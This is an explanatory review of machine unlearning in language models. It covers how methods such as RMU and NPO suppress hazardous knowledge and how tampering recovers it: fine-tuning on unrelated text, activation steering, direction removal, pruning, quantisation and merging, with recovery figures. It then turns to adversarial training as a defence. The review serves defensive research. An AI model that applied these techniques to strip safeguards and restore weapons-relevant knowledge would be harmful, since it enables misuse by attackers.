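# Adversarial training against diverse tampering as a defence for unlearned language models

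## Unlearning in language models and why it can be undone

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without affecting its other abilities. Interest in it began with privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their data deleted. A second motive later emerged for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because some of what they learn from the internet could help a person make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Developers could in principle remove such text from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is cheaper, but so far it is also easy to reverse.

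A language model is a calculation that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The calculation uses numbers called weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Even a small model has several billion of them. For each prompt, the model also computes new numbers, called activations. The calculation runs through a few dozen layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations for every token, which the next layer works from. Training sets the weights by measuring how badly the model predicts some text (the loss), calculating which tiny change to each weight would reduce that loss, making those changes, and repeating the process many times. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure briefly on a finished model, with much less text.

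*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes knowledge as distributed over a model's parameters and entangled with other knowledge, so a fact cannot simply be deleted. Most unlearning methods therefore train the model further on two bodies of text: a forget set, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. Ideally, according to *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the model should end up behaving like one trained only on the retain set. Removing the target knowledge is not enough, since a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would do that and be useless.

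The ideal is harder to define for hazardous knowledge, because nobody has a list of every document from which a model learned virology, for example. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore use a sample of relevant papers as the forget set and hope that the model will lose knowledge of the whole domain.

### Two ways to unlearn

The simplest method tries to run training backwards. Zhang and colleagues write the loss for this method, gradient ascent, as

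$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_F$ for the forget set, $x$ for a piece of text from it and $y$ for the text that comes next. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that continuation, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the forget set. Ordinary training minimises the same quantity with a minus sign in front. Without the minus sign, each update makes the true continuation less likely.

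This loss has no lower bound. It keeps decreasing as the probability falls, even from one in a thousand to one in a billion, long after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues found that in a toy classifier, the gradient for an example the classifier has already "forgotten" stays roughly constant in size, so the updates don't shrink. When they applied gradient ascent alone to a language model that had learned biographies of invented authors, its general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) examines the same failure inside the network and proves that the weights and gradients of a simple feedforward network can grow without bound.

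Adding a loss on the retain set to gradient ascent, a method called gradient difference, usually helps, although *Stable Forgetting* still measured excessive weight growth with it. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the unbounded loss with one that levels off as an example becomes unlikely. Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path rather than running training backwards, and that the model's internal representations of the material survive largely intact.

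Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, ignores the model's output and works on its activations. Pick a layer $\ell$. Draw one random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 and keep it for the whole run. Then train the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-h_{0}(t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

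Here $D_R$ is the retain set, $t$ runs over the tokens of a text $x$, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in $x$. The activation vector at layer $\ell$ is $h_\theta(t)$ in the model being trained and $h_0(t)$ in an unmodified copy of the original model. The constant $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term moves the activations for every forget-set token towards the same meaningless vector. The second term keeps the activations for retain-set text close to their original values.

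An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to make them resemble those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered. The method works by making the activations on hazardous text so large that later layers cannot process them. In their run on Yi-34B, activations on the forget set grew sharply after about 200 steps, while those on harmless biology text stayed close to the original. RMU updates weights in only three neighbouring layers, $\ell$ and the two before it. Li and colleagues noted that this may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

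### What the WMDP score measures

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to test whether unlearning works. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by specialists at a cost of over $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D gets the highest probability, so a model cannot get a low score merely by declining to answer.

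The questions are proxies, because publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would reveal that knowledge. They cover related material, such as a precursor to a dangerous technique or one component of it. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU.

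RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the public questions from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it lost much more on two related MMLU subjects. Its score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, which is about what guessing would give, and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security. Much of what these subjects cover is ordinary course material that no one wanted to remove.

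A model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer factual questions correctly but be unable to combine the facts into a plan. Some of the questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data, so a model may answer them from memory alone. Li and colleagues also point out that the test is static and that four-option multiple-choice questions miss anything that appears only in longer, more realistic tasks.

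Low scores are the bigger problem. A model can score low because it fails to express knowledge that is still in its weights, although Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model likely lacks the knowledge. A model too damaged to answer anything also scores near 25%, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that low WMDP accuracy alone is not sufficient evidence of selective forgetting. SCRUB, one of the rival methods in the original WMDP experiments, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 43.8% but also lowered its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43.

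### Suppressed or removed

Suppressed knowledge is knowledge that the weights still encode and the model no longer expresses. Removed knowledge is no longer in the weights at all. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the distinction an exact form. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Call the answer $Y$, the weights after training $\theta$, and the unlearning procedure $U$. The procedure has removed the answer if and only if

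$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. In plainer words: had history gone differently and the answer been 1949, the unlearned weights should not look predictably different.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so researchers try to recover the knowledge and see how hard it is. Li and colleagues made the first such attempts on RMU. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did barely better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards failed after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. But when they fine-tuned an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP-Cyber performance came back.

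That last result is ambiguous, because training on the forget set also teaches its contents afresh. Fine-tuning on text that does not contain the answers removes this ambiguity. When Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an RMU model on ten examples from the retain set in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports similar results with general web text, where 100 steps fully restored the biology score in most cases. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model biosecurity, so the knowledge must have remained after unlearning.

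Deeb and Roger reach the same conclusion with a cleaner design. They made a model unlearn a set of mutually independent facts, let the attacker train it on most of them, and tested it on the rest. For facts learned in the model's original training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy with every unlearning method they tested.

Failure to recover knowledge without further training is weak evidence that it is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts, worked examples in the prompt and reducing the weights to 4-bit precision all failed to recover knowledge from a model unlearned by gradient ascent. Knowledge lost in this way can still return once an attacker updates the weights. Shankar and colleagues surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found no method that achieves "true forgetting", which they define as equivalence to a model retrained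 without the forget set.

How much this matters depends on who makes the last change to the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Customers may fine-tune the model through the company's interface, but the company can apply unlearning after they finish and before the model answers anything. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, the attacker makes the last change, in private and with as many attempts as they like. Li and colleagues state that their work does not address this case.

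Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once it has been released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast a flawed GPT-4o update, which OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn. They also acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. So the realistic aim is to make tampering harder. An attacker can recover suppressed knowledge in a few minutes with almost any text, but if the knowledge is gone, they have to find the hazardous material and teach it to the model. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much even that would hinder an attacker, since thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars.

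### How much comes back

Comparing attacks and defences takes a common measure. The recovery fraction is the share of the accuracy lost through unlearning that an attack restores:

$$R=\frac{\text{accuracy after attack}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

$R$ is 0 when the attack has gained nothing and 1 when it has completely undone the unlearning. The figures below are from Łucki and colleagues, for fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples. WMDP-Bio accuracy is in per cent, and the last column is calculated from the others. The DPO (direct preference optimization) row shows ordinary safety training, which taught the model to refuse these questions and was not intended to remove any knowledge.

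| Method | Original | After training | After attack | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 0.92 |
| DPO (refusal) | 64.4 | 27.9 | 57.0 | 0.80 |
| NPO | 64.4 | 29.5 | 52.7 | 0.66 |

RMU did worse than plain refusal training on this attack, even though it was promoted as going deeper. NPO did best, but with 1,000 retain-set examples, Łucki and colleagues recovered the original performance for all three methods. A recovery fraction means little without the attack budget (the limit on the attacker's steps, data, compute or size of change).

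The fraction is also noisier when unlearning lowered the score only a little. In Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the score by 32.5 points in biology and 15.8 in cybersecurity, so a random error of two points changes $R$ by about 0.06 in biology and 0.13 in cybersecurity.

Other papers measure recovery differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Deeb and Roger's 88% is a recovery rate, which is the accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same attack. This rate does not subtract the accuracy a model gets by guessing, so if the original scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing still has a recovery rate of 0.38, though its recovery fraction would be zero. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the probabilities that the original and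 restored models give to each next token, using a score that approaches 1 as those probabilities converge.

### Training against the attacker

If tampering undoes unlearning, an obvious response is to tamper with the model during training and teach it to hold up. This is adversarial training: train on the worst case that a simulated attacker can find. As a formula,

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}K\big(a(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

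As before, $\theta$ is the weights, which the defender controls. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of tampering attacks that the simulated attacker may use within its budget, and $a(\theta)$ is the model after an attack $a$ from that set, whether the attack altered weights or activations. $K$ measures how much forget-set knowledge the tampered model shows, for instance the average log-probability it assigns to forget-set text. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the prediction loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much that loss counts in the defender's objective.

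In the program's inner loop, the simulated attacker starts from the current model and searches $\mathcal{A}$ for the change that restores the most knowledge. In the outer loop, the defender adjusts $\theta$ so that the same change would restore less, while keeping the retain loss low. The attacker then searches again from the new weights. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the option of leaving the model unchanged, and $K$ is the log-probability just mentioned, the formula reduces to gradient difference, so plain unlearning is the special case in which the defender expects no attack.

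Deeb and Roger write down a similar min-max problem for unlearning in general, with the maximum running over all possible attacks. A real training run cannot search over every attack, so someone has to choose a set $\mathcal{A}$, and there is a strong incentive to keep it small because every outer step needs at least one inner search. The objective does not train the model to resist attacks outside $\mathcal{A}$, so any resistance it has to them is a by-product.

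So far, the sets of attacks simulated in training have been small. Latent adversarial training (LAT) simulates an attacker who perturbs activations, and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates one who fine-tunes the weights. Reviewing these and similar methods, Casper and colleagues observe that "they each only train against a narrow class of tampering attacks", and suggest that training against a more diverse assortment might give resistance that generalises better. They make this suggestion in a single sentence, without testing it, among several ideas for improving unlearning in a list of sixteen open problems. They add that training a finished model may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge or put them deeply out of reach, in which case widening $\mathcal{A}$ would not be enough.

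## The kinds of tampering an attacker with the weights can use

To widen $\mathcal{A}$, a defender has to know what could go into it. Each attack is a map from a model with weights $\theta$ to a changed model $a(\theta)$, and the attack budget $b$ decides which maps are within reach:

$$\mathcal{A}_b=\{a:\ \text{cost}(a)\le b\}$$

The difficulty of an attack depends on several factors. An attacker needs training examples and computing time, and may also need information, such as a copy of the original model or the name of the unlearning method. The attacker may also have to accept some damage to the model, which matters because an attack that restores the model's knowledge of virology but ruins its grammar is of little use.

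Papers differ widely in what information they assume the attacker has. Łucki and colleagues let the attacker compare the unlearned model with the original, or with a copy whose protections the attacker has already stripped by fine-tuning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. According to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations assume an even weaker attacker, who can only send prompts and read the answers. That assumption is wrong for an open-weight model, because an attacker can modify the weights directly.

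Prompting doesn't count as tampering because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can still draw out knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Li and colleagues' automated prompt search had failed against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues adapted such a search to unlearned models and found a prompt prefix that raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

### Changing activations while the model runs

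A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, by looking it up in a table. Someone typing a prompt can only use vectors from that table, but an attacker with the weights can feed in any vector and use the model's gradients to search for one that makes a desired output more likely. Shankar and colleagues call these soft-prompt attacks and count them among the threats that unlearning has to withstand.

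Leo Schwinn and others have attacked unlearned models in this way. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) object in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* that such attacks count as successful if the right answer appears anywhere among the candidates. A list of candidates is little help to someone who doesn't already know which one is right.

Their own attack adds a steering vector. At a chosen layer, the activation vector $h$ becomes

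$$h'=h+c\,v$$

where $v$ is a direction and $c$ sets how far to push. To find $v$, they compare the activations for a question about the forgotten subject with the average activations for versions of the question that have other names in place of the telling ones. The difference should point towards the subject. This attacker needs no training run, no original model and no knowledge of the answers, but does have to sample a great many answers and look for the words that come up most often.

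Seyitoğlu and colleagues tried steering on a Llama-2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, using 62 questions. They ranked the sampled answers by how often their words appeared and measured the chance that a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for pure guessing. This chance was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering, so steering closed about three-quarters of the gap.

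Steering then failed on two other targets. On TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, it left the right answer as rare as before, or made it rarer, for almost all of 40 questions. In a model where an editing method called ROME had overwritten single facts, steering weakened the false answer but didn't bring back the true one. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suspect that a model has many routes to a fact about Harry Potter and perhaps only one to an invented author's birthplace. They may be right, but each of the three tests also used a different base model and unlearning method, so the breadth of the subject may not be what explains the results.

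An attacker can also take a direction away. If $r$ is a vector of length 1, then

$$h'=h-(r\cdot h)\,r$$

has nothing left along $r$ and is otherwise the same as $h$. Łucki and colleagues looked for the directions, one per layer, that separate the unlearned model's activations from the original's, and removed them as the model ran. With RMU, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose to 64.7%, a shade above the original model's 64.4%, and the general MMLU score did not suffer. This makes sense, since the attack takes out RMU's push towards one fixed vector. NPO has no such built-in direction, and the same attack brought it only to 45.1% while lowering its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%.

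Łucki and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that doesn't require comparison with the original model. They report that Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had reached 54.2% on RMU by removing a single direction across all layers.

### Fine-tuning, on relevant text or almost any other

Fine-tuning changes the weights. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, write a relearning attack as a search for a weight change $\delta$:

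$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell_{\text{relearn}}\big(\theta_u+\delta\mid D_{\text{relearn}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model's weights, $D_{\text{relearn}}$ is the attacker's text and $\ell_{\text{relearn}}$ is the training loss on that text. In full fine-tuning, $\delta$ can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them, $W'=W+BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 product has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. LoRA therefore needs less memory than full fine-tuning, but it limits the changes the attacker can make.

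In their attack, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on ten examples from the retain set, and they call these examples unrelated. The retain set shares no text with the forget set, but it includes general biology. The attack therefore doesn't show that any text would work, although *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* came close to showing that with general web text.

Hu and colleagues named this attack benign relearning. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on public text about the general subject that doesn't directly answer any test question. The attacker could also do this through a company's fine-tuning service, without holding the weights. The researchers took 70 WMDP questions, removed the answer options, and had a language model score the replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning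 raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2, recovering 83 to 85% of the loss.

In those three cases, Hu and colleagues did the unlearning with LoRA, which they found makes it easier to reverse. With RMU, however, they easily recovered multiple-choice answers but could not get the model to complete sentences again. The attack worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

Hu and colleagues built a toy case to study why fine-tuning on text without the answers can bring the answers back. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark", which the model had not seen since the unlearning. The unlearning had made each name improbable but left the link between them in place. The effect depended on how strongly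 the model had linked the two names. At the latest checkpoint, the pair returned in 100% of tests if it had appeared seven times, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

An attacker may not need text on the forgotten topic. A benchmark called BLUR reported that such text is needed, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, think that unequal amounts of training may explain this result. BLUR's datasets differed in size, and one pass through a larger dataset means more updates to the weights. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler recovered about as much as text about Harry Potter.

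They then compared relearning data that shared the forgotten topic with data that shared the form of the test question. They made a Llama-2 model forget ten of TOFU's authors and checked whether, after relearning, it would again state an author's full name when asked. One relearning dataset contained other questions about the same ten authors, and another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The full-name questions restored more names under all three unlearning methods. In one setting they did so within a few updates, while the questions about the same ten authors restored none.

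This is odd because the on-topic answers contain the names that the model should have lost, while the same-form answers never do. Plausibly, unlearning had mostly broken the habit of answering that sort of question, and practice on any question of the same form repairs it. Hu and colleagues' toy case contains a similar hint. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish did.

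TOFU's questions are more uniform than scientific papers, so sentence form may matter less for hazardous biology. Still, a fine-tuning service that screened uploads only for dangerous topics would let this kind of data through. Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, which suppressed benign relearning in their tests.

### Editing weights without training

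Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. The attacker needs some text from the forgotten domain and some general text to find weights that matter for only one of them. Łucki and colleagues found that zeroing 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 54.0%. They list pruning among methods that "do not modify model weights", although it does change the weights it sets to zero. They seem to mean that pruning cannot add knowledge.

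Łucki and colleagues ran all these attacks on the same three models, so the recovery fractions are comparable. The figures below are calculated from their WMDP-Bio accuracies, with refusal training (DPO) again as the comparison.

| Attack | RMU | DPO (refusal) | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing directions | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
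| Pruning | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

NPO does best in every row, but how well it holds up depends on the attack. Pruning recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, while using ten retain-set examples recovers about two-thirds, so testing only pruning would overstate NPO's robustness.

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, usually by averaging them. Hobbyists do this all the time to blend the talents of different fine-tuned models. Suppose that the second model is another descendant of the original weights $\theta_0$ and has never gone through unlearning, so that its weights are $\theta_0+\tau$. A merge that gives it a share $\alpha$ produces

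$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\,(\theta_0+\tau)=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)(\theta_u-\theta_0)+\alpha\tau$$

With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the merged model keeps half of the change that unlearning made. We would need experiments to know whether half is enough to suppress anything, and tests of merging on unlearned models are hard to find.

An attacker could also write facts directly into the weights with an editing method such as ROME. But they would have to supply the facts themselves, so this would teach the model rather than recover what it knew before unlearning.

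### Quantisation and other accidents

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The simplest kind divides the range of the weights into steps of equal width and moves each weight to the nearest one. With $N$ bits, the width of a step is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can restore unlearned knowledge without data, training or any intent to do so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind NPO, tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods that also train on a retain set kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation to 8 bits changed little.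 Two more sophisticated 4-bit methods, which use general text to keep rounding errors small, restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding.

Their explanation is that unlearning changes the weights too little to survive coarse rounding. In their example, the largest weight in a layer is 200. Rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to 0 and the change is lost. At 8 bits the steps are about 1.6, so the two values round to roughly 3.1 and 7.8, and most of the change survives.

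If a weight is equally likely to sit anywhere within its step, a change of size $\delta<\Delta$ disappears with probability $1-\delta/\Delta$. A change of half a step disappears half the time, and a change of a tenth of a step disappears nine times in ten. *QUAIL* (2026), which analyses the same failure, warns about changes smaller than half a step, but there is no sharp threshold.

Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes, because large ones damage the model. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent, with no retain set used in training, survived 4-bit quantisation in these experiments, but only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates confined to the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. In one case, this cut verbatim reproduction of the books after quantisation from 66.0 to 0 on a scale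 of 100. In another, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

They also quantised a model unlearned with both RMU and latent adversarial training (LAT), and its verbatim reproduction score rose from 11.7 to 43.0. A model that had never seen the books scored 14.3. This result is only weak evidence against LAT applied with more care, because the unlearned model's retain-set score was already zero before quantisation.

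Lang and colleagues describe relearning attacks as intentional changes to the weights and quantisation as an unintentional one. The same map can be either. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own notes may undo the unlearning without ever learning that there was any, while an attacker may run the same procedure deliberately. What differs is how the map gets chosen. The attacker looks for the worst one the budget allows, but ordinary users draw from whatever changes are common, with some probability distribution $P$. With $K$ again standing for the forget-set knowledge that the tampered model shows, the two risks are

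$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_b}K\big(a(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\Big[K\big(a(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

If every common change belongs to $\mathcal{A}_b$, the average can't exceed the maximum, so a defence that held against the worst case would also cover accidents. But if the defender simulates only fine-tuning, for example, quantisation may lie outside the set, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it. Developers can at least test for many accidents before release, because the number of popular ways to compress a model is limited.

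### Where weight attacks and activation attacks meet

So far the attacks have fallen into two groups, according to whether the attacker alters activations or weights. The division is less solid than it looks. Many steps inside a model have the form $y=Wx+b$, where $x$ is the incoming vector, $W$ a matrix of weights and $b$ a vector of weights called the bias. Adding a constant steering vector $v$ to the output gives

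$$(Wx+b)+v=Wx+(b+v)$$

which is the same as editing the bias. If the layer has no bias, someone with the weights can add one.

Removing a direction works in a similar way. Leave out the bias for simplicity. The part of $y$ along the unit vector $r$ is $(r\cdot y)\,r$, or $rr^{\top}y$ in matrix notation, so that

$$y-rr^{\top}y=(I-rr^{\top})\,Wx$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. An attacker who removes $r$ from the output each time the model runs gets exactly the same results as one who replaces $W$ once with $(I-rr^{\top})W$ and then leaves the model alone.

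In two dimensions, let $r=(1,0)$ and suppose that

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The output $(3,2)$ has a component of 3 along $r$, and removing it leaves $(0,2)$. Now edit the weights instead:

$$(I-rr^{\top})W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

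Applied to $x$, the new matrix also gives $(0,2)$. The two methods agree for every other input as well.

Steering with the constant vector $(-3,0)$ would also turn $(3,2)$ into $(0,2)$, but the two attacks give different results for the input $(1,0)$. The original output is $(1,0)$, removing $r$ gives $(0,0)$, and steering gives $(-2,0)$. So two activation attacks can differ even when one of them is identical to a weight attack. The edited matrix equals $W-r(r^{\top}W)$, and the subtracted part has rank 1, so removing a direction from one layer's output is a special case of the low-rank change that LoRA makes.

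Real attacks are not always this easy to reproduce by editing weights. Seyitoğlu and colleagues compute a new steering vector for each question and add it only while the model produces the first token of its answer, which a fixed bias cannot do. In most language models, each layer also adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network, so an attacker who wants to remove $r$ from the total has to edit every matrix that contributes to it. If the direction changes from layer to layer, as in Łucki and colleagues' attack, even editing all of those matrices doesn't give an exact match.

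An approximate match may still be possible. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use one as a method of unlearning. They want to shift a layer's output by a fixed vector on forget-set text, so that the model says it cannot answer, and to leave the output alone on retain-set text. They stack the layer's inputs for both sets in a matrix $H$ and the outputs they want in a matrix $A$, and fit new weights by least squares:

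$$\widehat{W}=(H^{\top}H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}A$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. (Here each input is a row, so the weights multiply from the right.) The result is an ordinary weight matrix that behaves, as nearly as the fit allows, like a steering vector that switches on only for certain text. An attacker could fit a shift in the opposite direction by the same means.

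A defender might try to train against diverse tampering by simulating the removal of $r$ from a layer's output and then the matching edit to $W$. This trains the model twice against the same attack, even though a list would show two types. Attacks with the same name can also differ. "Fine-tuning" includes training on five examples from the forget set and training on a few pages of filler text, and there is no reason to expect these to change a model in the same way.

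Diversity therefore has to be judged by what attacks do to the model. One way to measure it is to run two tampered models on the same texts and compare their predictions:

$$D(a,a')=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{a(\theta)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{a'(\theta)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_{a(\theta)}(\cdot\mid x)$ is the tampered model's next-token probabilities after the text $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are the same. $D$ between removing $r$ and making the matching edit to $W$ is exactly zero. The average must cover many texts from both the forget set and the retain set, because a test on the input $(1,2)$ alone could not distinguish steering by $(-3,0)$ from removing $r$.

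## Training against changes to activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attacker alters activations (also called latents). Simulating this attacker takes much less compute than simulating one who fine-tunes, because the inner loop only has to find a vector for each text and never trains the model. Many defenders also hope that a model that withstands altered activations will withstand altered weights. There is a decent theoretical reason for that hope, but the experiments give it little support.

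### How latent adversarial training works

Cut the model in two after some layer. The lower part, $f_\theta$, turns a text $x$ into activations, and the upper part, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. Normally the model computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$. The simulated attacker adds a vector $\delta$ at the cut, and the defender trains the weights to behave well anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use an objective of this form:

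$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the output that the defender wants for the text $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. There are two ways to choose $\delta_i$. An untargeted attacker pushes the model away from the wanted output, whatever it produces instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

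A targeted attacker pulls the model towards a particular unwanted output $\tilde y_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

In both cases, $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the change. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the activations with those of a text that states the answer, and no amount of training would help.

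The usual way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and starts from a small vector. At each step it works out which way to move $\delta$ to lower the attacker's loss, moves it a little, and shortens it if it has grown too long:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}\big),\qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|}\Big)$$

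where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that $\varepsilon=2$ and a step lands on $(3,4)$, which has length 5. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings it back to $(1.2,1.6)$, which has length 2 and points the same way. After a few steps the outer loop takes over. It keeps $\delta$ in place, computes the defender's loss on the perturbed activations, and updates $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The next batch of text gets new perturbations.

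LAT takes little compute for a form of adversarial training. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training with LAT needed 9 times as many forward and backward passes through the model as refusal training alone. R2D2, a method that searches for adversarial text, needed 6,558 times as many.

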